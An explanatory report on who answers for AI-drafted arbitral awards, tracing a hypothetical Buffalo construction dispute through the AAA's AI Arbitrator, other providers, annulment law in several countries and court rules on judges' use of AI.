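# Who answers for AI arbitral decisions: accountability and oversight of automated adjudication

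## What is an AI arbitral decision, and who has a hand in it?

In arbitration, a private decision-maker, called an arbitrator, makes a binding decision on a dispute because the parties have agreed to use one instead of a court. Businesses rely on arbitration for disputes in construction, shipping and cross-border trade, and in the United States many companies also require it in their contracts with customers and employees. The arbitrator is often a lawyer or retired judge and sometimes an engineer, and large cases may have three arbitrators. The final decision is called the award, and courts can enforce it much like one of their own judgments.

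Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), in force since November 2025, an AI system can draft an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary, and signs it. From here on, "AI award" means any award whose reasoning or outcome an AI system wholly or partly drafted or proposed, whether or not a human signed it. Several people and organisations help produce such an award, and if it is wrong, it is not obvious which of them must explain the mistake, correct it or pay for it.

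### From clause to enforced award

Arbitration rests on an agreement, most often a clause in a contract signed long before the dispute, though parties can also agree to arbitrate once a dispute exists. By agreeing, they normally give up the right to take the same dispute to court. The clause usually names an arbitral institution, such as the American Arbitration Association (AAA) or the London Court of International Arbitration, which administers the case and leaves the decision to the arbitrator. A careful clause also names the seat, which is the legal home of the arbitration and need not be where anyone meets. The courts of the seat supervise the arbitration and can annul (cancel) the award on limited grounds, which mostly concern the arbitrator's powers and the fairness of the procedure. American lawyers call this vacatur, and others call it setting aside. Most arbitrations have no appeal,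 in which a higher body corrects errors of law or fact.

In a hypothetical case, an electrical subcontractor in Buffalo wires a warehouse for a general contractor in Cleveland and sends a final invoice for $40,000. The contractor refuses to pay because part of the wiring failed inspection. Their contract provides for AAA arbitration with New York as the seat. The subcontractor files a claim and pays the fee, and the AAA notifies the contractor and appoints an arbitrator with no ties to either side. Both companies send in the contract, the inspection report and a few dozen emails. The arbitrator finds that the subcontractor did the work but should bear $6,000 of repairs, and signs an award for $34,000 with short reasons.

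If the contractor pays, the matter ends and no court reviews the award. If it does not, the subcontractor can ask a court to confirm the award, which turns it into a judgment, and the contractor can ask the court to annul it. For a sum this small, the court will probably be a state one, since federal courts take ordinary contract disputes between citizens of different states only above $75,000. An exception applies if the parties began in federal court. According to *Feliu Case Summaries June 2026* (Feliu, 2026), the Supreme Court ruled in *Jules v. Andre Balazs Properties* that a federal court with jurisdiction to pause a lawsuit for arbitration can also confirm or annul the resulting award.

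Now suppose the contractor keeps its money in a Toronto bank. The New York Convention, a 1958 treaty with more than 170 member states, obliges Canadian courts to enforce the American award unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Court judgments are usually harder to enforce abroad. The Toronto judge will not reconsider whether the wiring was defective, and the New York judge didn't either. Among those with power over the money, only the arbitrator has assessed the emails, so it matters a good deal how the arbitrator reached a conclusion about them.

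### Three degrees of AI involvement

AI's role in the Buffalo case can vary widely. At its most limited, AI is a tool for searching and summarising. The arbitrator asks it for a chronology of the emails or for the clause on inspections, then reads the material, decides the case and writes the award. An award made this way is not normally an AI award.

People in the field already work this way. In White & Case's *2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025), conducted with Queen Mary University of London, 64% of respondents had used AI for factual or legal research in the previous five years, and 91% expected to in the next five. Two-thirds thought it appropriate for arbitrators to have AI summarise submissions or evidence. The survey drew on over 2,400 responses and 117 interviews, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Early Insights from the 2025 Queen Mary University of London Arbitration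 Survey* (2025). Arbitrators themselves seem slower to use AI, or less open about it. Daily Journal's *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated* describes a straw poll of 15 arbitrators in Southern California. Twelve used no AI in their work, one used it to summarise testimony or exhibits, and none admitted to drafting with it. Fifteen people are too few to give a rate, and some may have been reluctant to disclose their use.

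Even this modest use can overlap with deciding the case. "Summarising the facts is part of the cognitive process of decision-making," one arbitrator told the White & Case researchers. If the contractor approved a cheaper cable in an email of 3 March and the AI summary leaves that email out, the arbitrator may decide the case without considering it.

Human sign-off goes much further. An AI system drafts the decision, and a human reviews it, may change it, and signs. The arbitrator in the Buffalo case would open the file and find the $34,000 already there, with reasons. Two providers offer this openly. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has a system for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses. In August 2026 ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian provider, announced aiADR for small claims, in which the system makes the findings and "reaches a decision" before a human arbitrator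 confirms that the reasoning is sound. The human may have less power over the draft at ADR Chambers than at the AAA. The AAA's rules let the human rewrite any part of it, whereas the ADR Chambers announcement mentions only a check, though a press release may leave things out.

Only 23% of the practitioners who responded to the White & Case survey thought it appropriate for arbitrators to use AI to draft the reasoning of an award, and only 31% thought it appropriate to use AI to assess the merits of the parties' submissions. The researchers had told them to assume that arbitrators would oversee the process and review the output, so they were objecting even to supervised drafting. The survey predates both products, and opinion may have changed since.

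Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AAA's system had not issued any awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The Buffalo invoice might not have qualified anyway. Hinckley Allen's *AI Arbitrator Is Paving the Way for the Future of Dispute Resolution* gives a limit of $25,000, which the AAA planned to raise, but the published rules contain no limit.

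An arbitrator can also use AI without disclosing it, by pasting the case file into a general chatbot and signing the output. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that a losing party in California has accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a case. Arbitration is confidential, so nobody can say how often this happens. It may be more common than official AI arbitration, which had produced no decisions by last spring.

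At the fully automated end, the system decides and no human takes part. The closest product on the market is Arbitrus.ai, which the start-up Fortuna Arbitration launched in February 2025. According to LawNext's *Is Arbitrus.ai, the First True AI Judge, the Future of Dispute Resolution* (2025), the company claims that it can fully replace human arbitrators, deliver decisions within 72 hours and cut the average cost from $100,000 to $10,000. Its rules (Fortuna Arbitration, 2025), however, permit it to use AI "to render and draft decisions" and reserve its right to have people review the system's work before it issues a ruling. The company can therefore choose whether to use human review, and a party cannot tell from the rules whether it will do so in a given case.

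Arbitrus.ai offers fully automated arbitration, but none of its awards is publicly known. Confidentiality may be hiding some. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that enforcement under the Federal Arbitration Act, a 1925 American statute, is questionable where no human signs off on the award. Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, treats whether algorithms can issue binding awards as an urgent question, and one that the statute's drafters would have found absurd.

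### What it means to answer for an award

Providers of AI arbitration can use the word "accountable" without promising much, because it is vague. A claim of accountability becomes testable when it specifies who must explain the decision, to whom, by what standard, and what happens if the explanation doesn't meet that standard.

Suppose the Buffalo award contains two mistakes. It subtracts the $6,000 for repairs twice, and it overlooks the email of 3 March. Under the American Arbitration Association's AI rules, either party can ask the human arbitrator within ten business days to fix an error of calculation, so the subcontractor gets the double deduction back. For that mistake all four parts have an answer, because the arbitrator must respond to the parties, the standard is correct arithmetic, and the consequence is a corrected award. The overlooked email is the more serious mistake, but the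 same rules forbid the arbitrator to revisit a decision on the claims. A court might hear a complaint, but it would ask whether the arbitrator had stayed within the powers the parties gave and treated them fairly, and an award that overlooks an email will seldom fail that test. The rules also exclude liability for both the Association and the arbitrator, so the subcontractor cannot recover the lost money from either, even though a named arbitrator signed the award.

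It helps to look at who controls what, since it makes little sense to hold someone accountable for something they could not have changed.

Where there is an arbitrator, the arbitrator controls the final text and the signature. The institution chooses the system, decides which disputes to admit, and determines who reviews the drafts and how long they have. The developer largely controls what the system learned from and how it turns a case file into a proposed result. The AAA shares the developer's role, since AAA-ICDR (the association and its international arm) built its system with QuantumBlack, the AI business of the consultancy McKinsey. Akin's *International Arbitration* reports that the training material included more than 1,500 construction awards. At Fortuna, the institution and the developer belong to the same small corporate group, which removes one possible check.

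Courts decide whether the award has any force, but only after a party brings it to them. Of the five, only public regulators could act before anyone has lost a case. They control who may offer the service and on what terms, to the extent that a legislature has given them that power. Bloomberg Government notes that American states already have some of this power through ethical rules and the licensing of arbitrators.

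### Two kinds of consent

Whether an outside body should supervise AI arbitration depends largely on how the parties agreed to it. Two construction companies of similar size, each with a lawyer, can compare institutions when they negotiate a contract, ask which AI system will read their documents, insist on a human arbitrator, or accept a cheap and rough process because the sums are small. If they later dislike an award, one can reasonably argue that they got what they bargained for, and that the state should do little more than make sure the process was the one they chose.

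A customer who taps "I agree" on a phone has done none of this, and a new employee signing a stack of forms has done little more. The company wrote the clause and uses it thousands of times, while the individual deals with it once, usually after something has gone wrong. Legal systems already differ on how much weight to give such consent. American law generally enforces arbitration clauses in standard-form contracts, while German law requires a consumer to sign a document containing only the arbitration agreement.

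With AI, whoever drafts the arbitration clause can also choose the model and its version. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, by three members of the dispute-resolution platform Kleros, describes a test on 99 customer complaints against Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. The experimenters gave AI models the same decision rules that human jurors had followed. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in fourteen, which was closer to the human result. Switching to the next version, Opus 4.8, changed eleven decisions, ten of them in the company's favour, and raised the company's win rate from 86% to 95%.

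Nobody knows the right answers to those 99 cases, so the newer model's stricter view of the burden of proof could be the better reading of the rules. Kleros, which decides disputes with panels of crowdsourced jurors, also has a commercial interest in the article's recommendation of panels of models. I think the point about incentives still holds, because it depends only on the difference between the models. A company with a large archive of complaints can run the same test before it drafts its terms, which its customers cannot do.

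Fortuna Arbitration's rules allow it to sell either side a prediction of how its system is likely to rule before anyone files a case. Neither side has to disclose the purchase, and the rules presume that both have made one. Two companies with lawyers might find the prediction useful in reaching a settlement, but a consumer is unlikely to know that the service exists. By agreeing to the rules, the parties also waive any right to challenge Fortuna on the ground that its use of AI is unconscionable, though it is unclear whether a court would hold a consumer to that waiver.

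Companies, too, can lack a say in how their disputes are arbitrated. A three-person electrical firm that wants the Cleveland job signs the general contractor's form, and may have no more say over the arbitration clause than a phone customer has. For such a firm, the freedom to refuse the AI process later matters more than its earlier signature. The American Arbitration Association's rules provide some of that freedom, because a case under an ordinary AAA clause moves to the ordinary AAA procedure if the responding party does not agree to the AI process. That protection would weaken if businesses wrote the AI process into their standard forms, since advance agreement is one of the two routes into it that Quinn Emanuel describes. The AAA has so far confined the system to construction companies, but it told Bloomberg Government that it expects to expand into consumer and employment disputes,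 where the consumer or employee has usually not negotiated any of the terms.

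## How are human arbitrators and judges held to account?

A human arbitrator can overlook the email of 3 March as easily as an AI system can. If the subcontractor had sued in a Buffalo court and the judge had missed the email, a higher court could have read it and changed the result, but an arbitrator's award would almost certainly stand despite the same mistake. Arbitration leaves many human errors uncorrected, so it would be unfair to blame AI for every error that nobody corrects.

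### When a judge gets it wrong

A New York judge who tries a case without a jury has to state the facts on which the decision rests. The loser usually has 30 days to appeal, and the appeal court can review both law and fact. It decides points of law afresh but defers more to the trial judge's findings of fact, especially where the judge watched a witness testify. That reason for deferring is weak when the evidence is an email. Federal appeal courts work in much the same way and overturn a judge's finding of fact only if it is clearly wrong.

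An appeal over $6,000 would probably cost more than that, so the subcontractor might not bring one. The right to appeal still gives judges cause to write their reasons carefully, even in cases that nobody appeals, because other judges may read them. Court files are also mostly public, so lawyers with no stake in the case can criticise the ruling. Later judges may have to decide whether to follow it. Juries are the main exception, since they normally give no reasons.

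Disciplining a judge does not change the ruling. Under a 1980 federal statute, anyone can file a complaint against a federal judge, but the chief judge who receives it can dismiss it if it only disputes a decision. A judge can be sanctioned for taking bribes or abusing staff, but not for honestly misreading a contract. Only Congress can remove a federal judge, and the Senate has convicted eight in the country's history. Most state judges have less job security, because they face voters at some point or answer to a commission that can discipline them.

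### Checks on an arbitrator before the award

Arbitration relies more on choosing the right person at the start. According to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), California's arbitration statute requires a neutral arbitrator to disclose anything that could make an informed person reasonably doubt their impartiality. Most arbitration laws and institutional rules impose a similar duty.

A court can set aside an award because the arbitrator failed to disclose business dealings with a party, even if the arbitrator was fair. In *Commonwealth Coatings v. Continental Casualty* (1968), a painting subcontractor lost an arbitration and then learned that the supposedly neutral arbitrator, an engineering consultant, had earned about $12,000 from the main contractor over several years. The subcontractor did not allege actual bias, but the US Supreme Court held that the award had to be set aside because the consultant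 had not disclosed those dealings.

A party that discovers such a tie during the case can challenge the arbitrator. The UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template statute that about 90 countries have adopted in some form, gives the party 15 days unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The party must show "justifiable doubts" about the arbitrator's impartiality or independence, or that the arbitrator lacks a qualification the parties had agreed on. The arbitrators rule on the challenge first, and a party that loses has 30 days to go to court. If an institution runs the case, it usually decides the challenge instead. English judges can also remove an arbitrator who fails to conduct the case properly and so causes substantial injustice. American federal courts generally wait until there is an award before hearing complaints about an arbitrator.

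These procedures do little about an arbitrator who has no ties to anyone but reads carelessly. A few institutions address that problem by checking draft awards. The best known is the International Court of Arbitration of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which despite its name is an administrative body and does not decide disputes. Under the ICC's rules, arbitrators must submit every award to the ICC Court in draft before they sign it. The Court can require changes of form, and the arbitrators cannot issue the award until it has approved the form. On substance, it can only draw their attention to a point, which they may ignore.

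A second reader of this kind can notice a claim left undecided in the draft, a contradiction between two paragraphs or an interest calculation that doesn't add up. But the ICC's reviewers do not rehear the evidence, so they would probably miss an email left out of the draft. The Singapore International Arbitration Centre has a similar procedure, while the London Court of International Arbitration's rules have no equivalent.

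Reputation matters as well, because arbitrators depend on appointments. A lawyer who has seen an arbitrator arrive unprepared will tell colleagues, and at a large firm that information reaches many future clients. But awards are mostly confidential, so a three-person electrical firm has little information for comparing candidates. Depending on appointments also gives arbitrators who want more work a reason to please a party that appears in arbitration every month over one that appears once.

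### Grounds and deadlines for annulment

Section 10 of the US Federal Arbitration Act provides four grounds for annulling an award:

- Someone obtained the award by corruption, fraud or "undue means".
- An arbitrator was corrupt or evidently partial.
- The arbitrators misbehaved in a way that harmed a party's rights, for example by refusing to hear important evidence or to postpone a hearing for good reason.
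- The arbitrators exceeded their powers, or used them so badly that they made no final and definite award on the matter.

Section 12 gives the losing party three months after the arbitrators file or deliver the award to serve notice of its application. New York's statute, which a state court in the Buffalo case might apply, allows 90 days. Under section 11, courts can also correct an obvious miscalculation without annulling the award.

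Article 34 of the Model Law lists different grounds but has a similar scope. A court can annul an award if the party challenging it proves that the arbitration agreement was invalid, that a party to the agreement lacked legal capacity, that the challenger received no proper notice or could not present its case, that the award deals with matters outside the agreement, or that the appointment of the arbitrators or the procedure departed from what the parties had agreed. The court can also annul the award on its own initiative if local law does not allow arbitration of that kind of dispute or if the award conflicts with public policy. A party has three months from the day it receives the award to apply for annulment.

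English law has the shortest deadline, normally 28 days from the date of the award, and the widest review. Section 67 of the Arbitration Act 1996 covers jurisdiction, meaning whether the arbitrators had authority over the dispute. Since August 2025, an amending statute has limited the ability of a party that took part in the arbitration to reargue jurisdiction in court with new evidence once the arbitrators have ruled on it. Section 68 covers nine kinds of serious irregularity, including unfair procedure, failure to deal with every issue and an award obtained by fraud. The applicant must also show substantial injustice. Section 69 allows a true appeal, but only on points of law.

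None of this helps the Buffalo subcontractor much. It might have had a ground under section 10 if the arbitrator had refused to admit the email, but probably not if the arbitrator admitted it and then forgot it. English judges also tend to treat a missed document as part of the arbitrators' weighing of the evidence, which the court should not repeat.

Annulment works against serious fraud, at least when the loser can afford to uncover it. In 2017 arbitrators in London ordered Nigeria to pay $6.6 billion to Process & Industrial Developments, a small company with a failed gas contract. Interest had raised the sum to about $11 billion by October 2023, when an English judge found that the company had bribed an official, relied on false evidence and kept Nigeria's confidential legal documents during the arbitration. The arbitrators had noticed none of the fraud. Nigeria needed special permission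 to bring the challenge because it had missed the 28-day deadline by years.

### Why a plain legal error usually survives

The toy company Mattel leased a factory site in Oregon where the well water was found to contain a toxic solvent, and the landlord, Hall Street Associates, wanted Mattel to cover the cost. They agreed to arbitrate, on the condition that a court should annul the award if the arbitrator's conclusions of law were wrong. The arbitrator ruled for Mattel, but the trial judge considered the arbitrator's reading of the lease legally wrong and annulled the award, as the parties had agreed.

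In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that parties cannot by contract add to the Federal Arbitration Act's grounds for vacating or changing an award. The majority reasoned that a court "must" confirm an award unless one of those grounds applies, and that the grounds concern extreme conduct such as corruption, which is very different from an ordinary mistake. It also worried that full review would turn arbitration into a first round before litigation. The dissenters answered that the Act's whole purpose was to enforce arbitration agreements as written, including this one. Their objection has some force where, as in this case, two companies with lawyers negotiated the clause.

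The ruling left other routes to review open. Later in 2008 the California Supreme Court allowed parties to agree that courts could review awards for legal error under that state's arbitration statute. Some federal appeal courts will still annul an award if the arbitrator knew the law and deliberately ignored it, although others think *Hall Street* ended that doctrine. Neither group will annul an award for a sincere mistake. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), the US Supreme Court said that an arbitrator's reading of a contract stands, however good or bad it is.

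England is more generous in allowing appeals on questions of law, but it restricts them. The parties can exclude such appeals in advance, and they do so whenever they adopt the ICC's or the London Court of International Arbitration's rules. Otherwise the loser needs either the other side's consent or the court's permission. A judge will normally give permission only if the arbitrators' answer was obviously wrong, or if the question has general public importance and their answer is open to serious doubt. The judge must also accept the arbitrators' findings of fact.

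Parties who want more protection can arrange for an appeal within arbitration. Under the American Arbitration Association's optional appellate rules, in use since 2013, a party has 30 days to appeal the award to a new panel of arbitrators. The panel can correct an error of law that is "material and prejudicial" and findings of fact that are "clearly erroneous", and it can replace the award with its own. The grain trade has long had appeal boards that hear the case again. An appeal over a missed email could succeed before either kind of panel. But both sides must agree to allow an appeal, and the winner has no reason to agree once there is an award. An appeal also adds another set of fees, which makes little sense in a dispute over a $40,000 invoice.

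### How often challenges succeed

Most challenges to arbitral awards fail. *The Commercial Court Report 2024–2025* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), which covers the main English court for these cases, counts 73 appeals on law, 48 irregularity challenges and 21 jurisdiction challenges in the year to September 2025. By October, judges had refused permission for 21 of the appeals, dismissed two others, and rejected 13 of the irregularity challenges and eight of the jurisdiction challenges. None of the 142 had succeeded, although more than half were still pending.

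The previous year's cases are further along, and their results look rather different. Three of 24 jurisdiction challenges succeeded, and eight of 39 irregularity challenges succeeded in part. Among cases that a judge had decided, the figures are three of 13 and eight of 15. These rates are well above the usual ones, though one unusual year proves little with numbers this small. 39 Essex Chambers' *Arbitration Act 1996* puts the success rate for both kinds of challenge at around 5% for a number of years, and A&O Shearman's *Commercial Court reveals surge in arbitration-related claims* gives 6% for jurisdiction, 4% for irregularity and 5% for appeals on law among applications filed in 2020–21. A few related disputes could account for the eight partial successes, which the official report does not explain.

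The 5% success rate does not show that 95% of awards are correct, because judges in section 67 and 68 cases do not ask whether the arbitrator reached the right result. A badly reasoned award can therefore survive a challenge. The figures also leave out every loser who took a lawyer's advice not to challenge, and nobody knows how many awards arbitrators make in London each year, since many arbitrations involve no institution that could count them. Five of the 39 challenges ended in settlement, which may have reduced what the loser had to pay.

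Appeals under section 69 come closest to measuring the quality of awards, because the judge considers whether the arbitrator got the law right. But they cover only cases in which the parties had not excluded the appeal, the loser was willing to pay for one, and the alleged error concerned law. The statistics don't cover errors of fact, though most invoice disputes depend on facts. If AI awards survive challenges as often as human ones, that will be equally weak evidence that they are accurate.

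### When judges use AI themselves

Some judges and their staff have already used AI badly, and the ordinary checks caught them. In the summer of 2025, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* notes that a Senate investigation into the judges' use of generative AI for drafting followed. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* reports that India's Supreme Court, on 2 July 2026, condemned two company-law tribunals for relying on AI-invented material "as if it were a precedent". In all these cases, someone could read the decision, see the error and bring it to someone with the power to act. Fewer people would see an invented precedent in a confidential award, and the winning party would be unlikely to complain about it.

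Court authorities have started to write rules for judges' use of AI, and they agree that a human must decide. *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024), written for the body that oversees Canada's federally appointed judges, states that no judge may delegate decision-making authority, "whether to a law clerk, administrative assistant, or computer program". The principle is older than the technology, and the guidelines quote a 2019 report by New York's judicial conduct commission on judges who rely too heavily on non-judges.

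The guidelines are not binding. The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) calls them "aspirational and advisory", but eleven courts told Canadian Lawyer that the principles shape how their judges use generative AI. Only three had rules for law clerks, who often prepare the material that a judge reads.

Felsky and Eltis also argue that Parliament cannot put a state agency in charge of how independent courts use AI. On their view, judges must supervise themselves, with appeals as a further check. The argument protects courts from the government, so a private company selling arbitration probably could not rely on it.

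One Canadian ruling suggests that the use of AI matters less when a court can examine the result. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a Federal Court judge reviewed an immigration decision that officials had made with AI input. The judge said the question was whether the decision was reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". A court hearing an annulment case usually cannot consider whether the award is reasonable, so a party may have nothing to challenge except how the arbitrator used AI.

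India's proposal is much more detailed. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would let courts use approved AI systems for research, translation and summaries, but would ban courts from reaching any judicial outcome by AI alone. They would also ban scoring people for bail or credibility. A judge could not excuse a plainly wrong decision by blaming an opaque system or an invented citation. Before a court adopted a system, the responsible authority would need an assessment of its training data and risks of error, and audits would continue afterwards. However, the officer responsible for using a tool could skip the check on its output by recording reasons in writing.

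The court published the draft on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 15 July. In late November the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026) still described the rules as a draft. The rules cover courts, public tribunals and statutory commissions, and do not mention private arbitration.

California has rules in force on courts' use of generative AI, but they are stricter about administrative work than about deciding cases. Under the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), a court that permits generative AI must have a policy for its staff and for judges' work outside deciding cases, and that policy must require them to take reasonable steps to verify the output. When deciding cases, judges are covered only by Standard 10.80, in effect since September 2025. Under it, they "should" take reasonable steps to check AI material and correct errors, keep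 confidential information out of public systems, avoid unlawful discrimination and remove biased content. They should also "consider whether to disclose" AI use in material for the public, so a judge who considers disclosure and decides against it has still followed the standard.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), an earlier version of that California bill would have made judges disclose whether they or anyone helping them had relied on generative AI to research or draft a ruling. Amendments in the summer of 2026 instead required the Judicial Council to revisit Standard 10.80, and the bill became law on 30 September with that weaker provision for judges. The same statute forbids arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI, so California's written rules are now stricter for arbitrators than for judges.

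The Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing an AI tool from the company Learned Hand in February 2026, under a contract of about $314,000. The tool combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. LAist reported in May that six judges and their research attorneys were using it, mainly for civil cases, to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. A tentative ruling is a provisional decision that a California judge can issue before a hearing, so the parties can argue against it. The parties may not know that AI wrote part of the ruling, because the court's policy requires disclosure only when AI has written the whole document.

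The court told reporters it tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, but the contract also permits testing on live cases. The court would not say whether the parties in affected cases know. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias but had published no results as of May. One Los Angeles judge, speaking anonymously about a possible extension to claims of racial bias in criminal cases, feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". An arbitrator who starts from a finished draft could get stuck in the same way. The court said in the spring that full use was months or even years away, and the Assembly committee described the pilot as continuing in July.

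A litigant in Los Angeles can appeal a bad ruling even without knowing whether AI played any part in it. The table lists who can correct each kind of fault when a human decides the case.

| Fault | If a judge decided | If an arbitrator decided |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in arithmetic | The judge | The arbitrator, within a short deadline; in the US, also a court if the slip is obvious and material |
| Error of law | An appeal court | Usually nobody; an English court under section 69, or an appeal panel if the parties agreed to one |
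| Error of fact, such as an overlooked email | An appeal court, with some deference to the judge | Usually nobody; an appeal panel if the parties agreed to one |
| Unfair procedure | An appeal court | A court at the seat, by annulment |
| Decision outside the decision-maker's powers | An appeal court | A court at the seat, by annulment |
| Undisclosed conflict of interest | The judge, by stepping aside, or an appeal court | The institution or, in many countries, a court, by removal; after the award, a court at the seat, by annulment |
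| Misconduct | A disciplinary body, which leaves the ruling in place | A court at the seat, if the misconduct affected the case; institutions and parties can stop appointing the arbitrator |

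## How does a working AI arbitrator operate, and what does its provider check?

The American Arbitration Association's AI system lets the parties read its summaries of the case and object to them before anyone decides, but it never shows them the draft award. When a human arbitrator makes a mistake, the losing party usually discovers it in the award, when little can be done about it. A misread email may therefore be easier to correct under the AI system if the error appears in a summary, but just as hard to correct if it first appears in the draft.

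### From filing to signature

Suppose the Buffalo subcontractor takes its $40,000 invoice to the AI platform. Under the American Arbitration Association's current rules, amended in February 2026, the subcontractor files an outline of the dispute with a copy of the contract, agrees to the AI process and pays $2,500. The Cleveland contractor then has ten business days to agree too. If it refuses, the subcontractor gets the $2,500 back and the case goes to ordinary arbitration.

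If the contractor agrees, the subcontractor has ten business days to upload its arguments and evidence, the contractor has ten to answer, and the subcontractor has ten more to reply. A counterclaim costs the contractor another $2,500 and adds a fourth round. There is no hearing, and the decision can be based only on what the parties uploaded.

The system summarises each document as it arrives, and the party that filed it can correct the summary. According to the American Arbitration Association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, the system then produces a summary of the whole case with the key issues and a timeline. Both parties can comment, and the human arbitrator receives their comments. If the email of 3 March is missing from the timeline, the subcontractor can point that out. Few human arbitrators show the parties their notes before deciding, so this is an improvement.

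The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) calls the parties the "first level of human oversight". How well they do that job will depend on who they are. Smaller companies and people without lawyers make up nearly 40% of the association's commercial and construction cases, according to its *Faster. Better. Smarter*. An electrician without a lawyer will probably notice a missing email, but may not notice that the summary misstates a rule of contract law.

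The AI system also picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's national roster. A party can object on grounds such as bias or lack of diligence. As the rules are written, the AAA then removes the arbitrator, apparently without first deciding whether the objection is justified. This is easier on the objecting party than the usual challenge procedure, although the system also picks the replacement.

From this point, only the arbitrator can see the system's screens. The system summarises the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, then analyses each issue and takes the arbitrator's feedback. Finally, it drafts an award with brief reasons, which the arbitrator can approve or rewrite. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, and the AAA can extend that time only in unusual circumstances.

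If the timeline included the email but the later analysis ignores it, only the arbitrator can notice. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says the draft will cite the record. Citations let the arbitrator check the evidence the draft relies on, but they don't help find a document the draft left out.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has described the AI's role in decisions in several ways. On its product page, it calls the AI "mainly" an analytical and summarising tool, while under the rules the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. In the AAA's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, Diana Didia, the executive in charge of the organisation's technology, distinguishes the system from tools that only summarise, because it proposes outcomes that the human must validate. The article calls this influence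 on the decision "intentional". Didia's description fits the workflow best, since the arbitrator receives a finished answer as well as an organised file.

### Training, scope and caseload

QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI business, helped the AAA build a model. According to McKinsey, the project also included a new way of developing software and a new sales effort.

Akin reports 1,500 or more training awards, while a 2025 Law360 article by construction lawyers Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler gives about 1,400 cases decided on documents alone. Both figures could be right if the larger one includes other construction cases. The AAA then refined the system with expert-labelled examples, and construction lawyers and arbitrators gave feedback during testing.

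A system trained on past awards learns how AAA arbitrators have usually decided, which may not be how they should have decided. Courts seldom correct awards, so any errors in them probably went into the training data. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that the system could reproduce old assumptions about liability, damages or the meaning of a clause. If it has learned a mistaken view of retention payments, for example, it could repeat the mistake in every draft it writes, whereas a single arbitrator with that view affects only their own cases.

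Bates and Torres-Fowler considered the construction data unusual and expected the AAA to have trouble finding comparable data in other fields. By December 2026, the AAA nevertheless offered the system for commercial as well as construction disputes, according to its product page, which does not give the number of commercial awards used in training. Cases must still involve only two parties and no witnesses. According to the AAA's *Release Notes* for July 2026, the platform also takes only claims for money and does not offer binding arbitration in California. The intake form now also includes a question about homeowners on either side, so the AAA may expect some individuals to use the system, or it may want to identify them for legal reasons.

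Nobody outside the AAA can say how the system has performed in real disputes. Quinn Emanuel reported no awards as of March. In December, the product page listed 17 human arbitrators and five industry prizes, but not the number of cases filed or awards issued. The AAA extended the system to a second field without publishing any results from the first.

### Two claims about speed

The AAA estimates the time saving at 20–25% in its public FAQ. It gave Akin a more ambitious projection that a small documents-only case would take about 30 to 45 days instead of the usual 60 to 75, which would be a saving of 40–50%. A saving of 20–25% would shorten the same case to between 45 and 60 days, so the two estimates overlap only at 45 days.

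The two estimates are compatible if the lower percentage is a minimum, and Quinn Emanuel does describe the savings as "starting at" 20–25%. Neither estimate can come from completed AI awards, because the AAA published the lower percentage in October 2025, before the launch, and Akin reported the higher projection in February 2026, before the first award. The product page still gives 20–25%, but now attributes it to "early results" rather than "early testing", the phrase in the October text.

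The deadlines in the rules are another reason for caution. Without a counterclaim, they add up to 45 business days, or about 63 calendar days, plus the time for the parties' comments. The arbitrator has only five of those 45 days and the parties have the rest, so an award within 30 days would require both companies to file well before their deadlines, however fast the AI drafts. Since July the platform has reset each deadline when the previous stage ends, so filing early now shortens the case.

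The AAA also claims that the AI process costs 35–45% less than ordinary arbitration, but the product page gives no price for ordinary arbitration. A party can at least see the $2,500 fee before it files.

### The AAA's internal checks

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has an AI Governance Committee that oversees the AI systems it builds or buys. In May, the AAA announced that Jennifer Reeves, previously at Quinn Emanuel, would chair the committee as the AAA's first vice president for legal AI governance (American Arbitration Association, 2026). Reeves works under the general counsel and with the technology team. The announcement names no other members, so an outsider cannot tell whether anyone on the committee is independent of the AAA.

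The committee's power to stop anything is also unclear. The American Arbitration Association's slides for UNCITRAL, the United Nations body behind the Model Law, list an ability to "slow, intervene, or pause expansion" (*Practical Exposure to AI*, 2026). The slides do not assign that power to the committee or anyone else. The platform's terms of use do let the AAA move cases to a process without AI if the system breaks down or raises "integrity concerns".

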